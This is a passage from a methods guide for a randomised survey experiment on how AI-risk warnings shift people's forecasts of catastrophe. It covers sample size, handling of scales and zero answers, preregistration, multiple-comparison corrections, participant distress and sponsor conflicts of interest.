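For two equal arms and an effect of d standard deviations, the number of people needed in each arm is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. If d is 0.2, n is about 392. If forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of this size is 4 points.

The first forecast reduces this number. Borm, Fransen and Lemmens (2007), in *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance*, show that if the two answers have a correlation of r, a regression that includes the first answer needs only 1 − r² times as many people. Comparing the changes between the two answers needs 2 − 2r times as many:

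| Correlation | Second answers only | Changes | Regression with first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 392 | 549 | 357 |
| 0.5 | 392 | 392 | 294 |
| 0.7 | 392 | 235 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 392 | 157 | 141 |

Subtracting the first answer is worse than ignoring it when the correlation between the two answers is below 0.5, because the subtraction adds more noise than it removes. In a large study, the regression is never worse than ignoring the first answer. The attitude scale needs all 392 people because participants answer it only once.

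A correlation of 0.8 is plausible but unproven for forecasts of catastrophe. In nine tests that compared separate groups, Jordan and colleagues found that asking a first question cut the standard error by 31% to 48%. The median cut, 41%, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.8. But their questions were about policies such as foreign aid, and people may be less consistent about the probability of a catastrophe. A pilot in which 100 people forecast twice would give the team a rough estimate of the correlation for its own study.

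The 141 people per arm is also a best-case minimum. Testing two main comparisons at 2.5% each, to allow for two chances of a false positive, raises the number to 171. Jordan and colleagues found that asking a first question shrank effects by about 20%, so a true effect of 0.2 would be measured as 0.16, which raises the number to 267. If the correlation is also 0.7 rather than 0.8, the number rises to 379, so the study aims for 400.

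Some people will leave before the end. If 20% leave, the team has to recruit 500 people to finish with 400. According to a University of York page on sample size, researchers often add 10% to 20% to allow for dropout. Adding 20% here would mean recruiting 480 people, of whom only 384 would finish.

Paying 2,000 people $12 an hour costs $8,000. The bonuses add at most $2,000, and paying $1 to each of the 70% of finishers who return after a month adds about $1,100. The total is about $11,000, plus the recruitment company's fee.

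### Effects the study would miss

Estimating the effect on choosers requires a larger sample because it involves dividing by the share who choose. If that share is 40%, the sample has to be 2.5², or 6.25, times as large, which raises it from 141 people per arm to 882. With 400 people, the choice arm can reliably detect only effects on choosers of about 0.3 standard deviations, or 6 points.

The ranking offers a cheaper estimate. If 40% of people rank the warning above beekeeping, each arm needs 353 people to include the necessary 141. This works only if people would choose the option they rank higher, which the choice arm tests directly. If 90% of people in that arm choose the option they ranked higher, the team can put more trust in the ranking estimate. If only 60% do, the team should report the result as an effect on people who say they prefer the warning, not on people who would choose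 it.

Short arguments may also have effects too small for this study to detect. Those in the AI Impacts poll raised forecasts by about 1.3 points, and detecting a rise of that size would take about 1,340 people per arm, even with a correlation of 0.8. The follow-up could also miss a small effect. About 280 people per arm should return, which is enough to detect a lasting effect of 4 points, but if the effect has faded to 2 points, detecting it would take 800 per arm.

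Field's survey of machine learning experts had about 22 people per text. With two arms of that size, a study can reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.84 standard deviations if people answer only after reading, or 0.5 if they also answer before reading and the two answers have a correlation of 0.8. If forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 points, those effects are 17 and 10 points.

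Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. Suppose the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations and a team with 22 people per arm uses the first answer. The team has about a 20% chance of a significant result, and only estimates above about 0.35 will be significant. Any effect it reports as significant will therefore be at least three-quarters too large.

### Points, log-odds or the share who moved

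The same answers can lead to opposite conclusions on different scales. Imagine that 100 people read the warning, that worried readers become more worried, and that sceptics find it so unconvincing that they become less worried. Nobody would have changed their forecast without it:

| Readers | First forecast | Second forecast | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 worried people | 40% | 50% | +10 | +0.41 |
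| 30 sceptics | 2% | 1% | −1 | −0.70 |
| 40 others | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 16.6% | 19.3% | +2.7 | −0.09 |

The average forecast rises by 2.7 percentage points, but the average log-odds fall because the sceptics halved their estimates while the worried readers raised their odds by only 50%. The same share of readers raised their forecasts as lowered them, so the warning had no effect by that measure.

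All three results are correct, but they measure different things. The change in percentage points shows how much people's perceived risk changed, while the change in log-odds shows how strongly they treated the text as evidence. The share of people who changed their estimate is easy to explain, but it counts a rise from 40% to 41% the same as one from 1% to 50%.

Researchers should calculate that share from recorded forecasts rather than ask people whether they changed their minds. Among people whose answers changed in the experiments by Jordan and colleagues, half said their views had stayed about the same, and another 11% reported a change opposite to the one their answers showed.

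This study uses percentage points for its main comparisons and reports log-odds alongside them. If the two disagree, as in the example, the team should separately analyze people whose first forecasts were low and people whose first forecasts were high. The reading can't affect who is in each group, because the team recorded the first forecasts before anyone read anything.

### Answers of 0% and 100%

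Points also work for any answer. To use log-odds, a researcher has to replace answers of 0% and 100% with other numbers, and the choice of numbers can determine the result. Suppose the warning moves 5% of its readers from 0% to 1% and affects nobody else. Average log-odds rise by 0.12 if the researcher replaces 0% with 0.1%, but by 0.46, about four times as much, if the replacement is 0.0001%.

Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, prove a general version of this for quantities such as earnings. When a treatment changes how many people are at zero, a researcher can make the average effect on a log-like scale as large or small as they want by changing the units. They reanalysed papers from the *American Economic Review*, and in half of them, a change equivalent to switching from dollars to cents altered the estimate by more than 100%. Log-odds have the same problem at both ends of the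 scale.

Trying several replacement values and reporting that the result is "robust" doesn't solve the problem. In the example, each tenfold cut in the replacement value adds about 2.3 × 5%, or 0.115, to the effect. Chen and Roth point out that such a check mainly measures what share of people the treatment moved away from zero. Reporting that share directly is simpler.

Dropping the zeros is worse if it is based on second forecasts. The warning has moved some people away from 0%, so the unrelated arm would lose more sceptics than the warning arm, and the two would no longer be comparable. Dropping people who gave 0% or 100% the first time keeps the arms comparable but still leaves out those with the firmest views.

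The team should therefore keep everyone. Anyone who enters 0% or 100% is asked whether they mean it literally, and those who don't can type a more exact number. For the log-odds analysis, the team counts answers below 0.1% as 0.1% and answers above 99.9% as 99.9%. This rule treats a move from 0% to 1% as a roughly tenfold rise in the odds, a judgement readers can dispute. It also hides any change between 1 in 30 million and 1 in 2,000. To express the effect as a percentage without replacing any answers, the team can divide the effect in points by the comparison group's average. In the earlier example, the effect of 2.7 points is 16% of the comparison group's average of 16.6%.

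### Registering the plan

A researcher who chooses the analysis after seeing the data can usually find a significant result among three scales, two catastrophe questions and several comparisons. Preregistration means publishing the plan beforehand in a registry that records the date. The plan should state the main outcome, the main comparisons, the scale, how answers of 0% and 100% will be handled, the reasons for excluding anyone, and the sample size at which recruitment stops. Borm and colleagues add that researchers should choose the regression's background variables in advance, because choosing them after seeing the data can produce spurious results.

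A small team could use Wang's (2026) registration, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, as a model. Participants state their expectations about AI, and the survey software then assigns them to reflect on their economic identity, their cultural identity or neither. The main outcome is how they divide $100 among four organisations. Wang plans for 200 to 267 people per arm and states that these samples could detect differences of 0.28 to 0.24 standard deviations, which matches the formula above.

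According to the registration, to detect that a treatment works differently on two equally large groups of people, the difference between the groups has to be 0.49 to 0.56 standard deviations, about twice the smallest treatment effect the study can detect overall. Wang's central question is about such a difference, so the study could easily miss a moderate one. The calculation doesn't allow for multiple tests, and the full analysis plan isn't public.

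In February 2026, Fossett registered the trial on beliefs about AI progress, about seven months after its stated start date of July 2025. An earlier analysis plan may exist, but the public can't check it.

Researchers can change their plan for good reasons, as long as they tell readers. Jordan and colleagues had registered one analysis of the spacing between questions, found no clear pattern with it, and explained in a footnote why they reported a simpler one. *CONSORT 2025 Statement*, by Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, sets out the current guideline for reporting randomised trials. Under its checklist, researchers should report important changes made after a trial began, including any unplanned outcome or analysis, and give the reason.

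### Correcting for many comparisons

In *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, Betai and Chen (2025) registered a trial with six texts about AI, a control group and six families of outcomes. Comparing each text with the control on each family takes 36 tests. If no text had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be an 84% chance of at least one significant result. Betai and Chen combine the questions within each family into an index, which avoids many more tests.

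The AI risk study can use Holm's method for its two main comparisons. The smaller p-value has to be below 0.025, and if it is, the larger one has to be below 0.05. If the p-values are 0.03 and 0.04, neither comparison is significant, though both would have been without the correction.

The secondary comparisons can use a more lenient method that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Ashkinaze and colleagues used a version of this method, treating each experiment as one family of tests. In their first experiment, the writing system strongly affected how close a problem felt to participants' own lives, but its effect on attitudes, compared with writing about an unrelated topic, had a p-value of about 0.19. The corrected figure was 0.071, which made this weak result look stronger, probably because the strong results in the same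 family suggested that most of the tested effects were real. The AI risk study should therefore keep its main comparisons in a separate family.

### Distress and debriefing

Some participants will find a warning about human extinction upsetting. Kestin and Soares concluded that their Harvard survey was not human subjects research because it was voluntary and anonymous, but anonymity doesn't make a talk about extinction less distressing. People at the Harvard event had at least chosen to hear about extinction, whereas a computer assigns people in the warning arm to read about it. The team should get approval from an ethics board before recruiting anyone, as Wang and Betai and Chen did.

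The consent form should mention human extinction. Field's consent form said that experts would read an excerpt from "an AI threat model or related material", which is probably clear enough for machine learning researchers but not for the public. An explicit form may put off anxious people, and the results would then apply less well to them. Losing these people won't make the arms differ, because everyone reads the same form before assignment.

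The fairest debriefing gives everyone both AI texts and the experts' and superforecasters' median forecasts of extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament. But if this happens on the first day, participants in every arm will have read the warning before the follow-up, making the warning's lasting effect impossible to estimate.

A reasonable compromise is to tell everyone on the first day that experts disagree widely about AI risk and that the text they read may have given only one side. The survey also asks how distressed they feel, and anyone who reports severe distress immediately gets the full debriefing and details of a support service. Everyone else gets the full debriefing after a month, including people who didn't return. The team should keep the distressed participants in the analysis, since they may be the ones whose forecasts changed most. The team should also agree with the ethics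 board on what level of distress would stop the study.

### Sponsors with a stake in the result

Many of the people most willing to fund such a study want a particular result. *Paper Summary* describes research on how well messages about AI risk work on Americans and the Dutch. The research was by Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about existential risks. The ERA Fellowship, an AI safety programme in Cambridge, funded Field's survey, and participants in the fellowship made up most of the safety researchers in his sample. An AI company would instead benefit from evidence that reassurance works.

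Researchers who follow the CONSORT guidelines report who funded a trial, the funder's role in its design, conduct, analysis and reporting, and the authors' conflicts of interest. Disclosure can give readers reason to be suspicious, but they can't tell from it whether the sponsor influenced the result. A sponsor could pick a strong warning and a weak sceptical text, and a randomised trial would still accurately measure the difference in their effects.

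The team can prevent much of this by agreeing in writing that the sponsor won't choose the texts, see the data first or delay publication. It can also label the arms only A, B, C and D in the data it gives the analyst, and reveal which is which after the analyst has run the planned comparisons. The analyst will recognise the choice arm, because its members read two different texts, but won't know whether a rise in arm A favours the sponsor.
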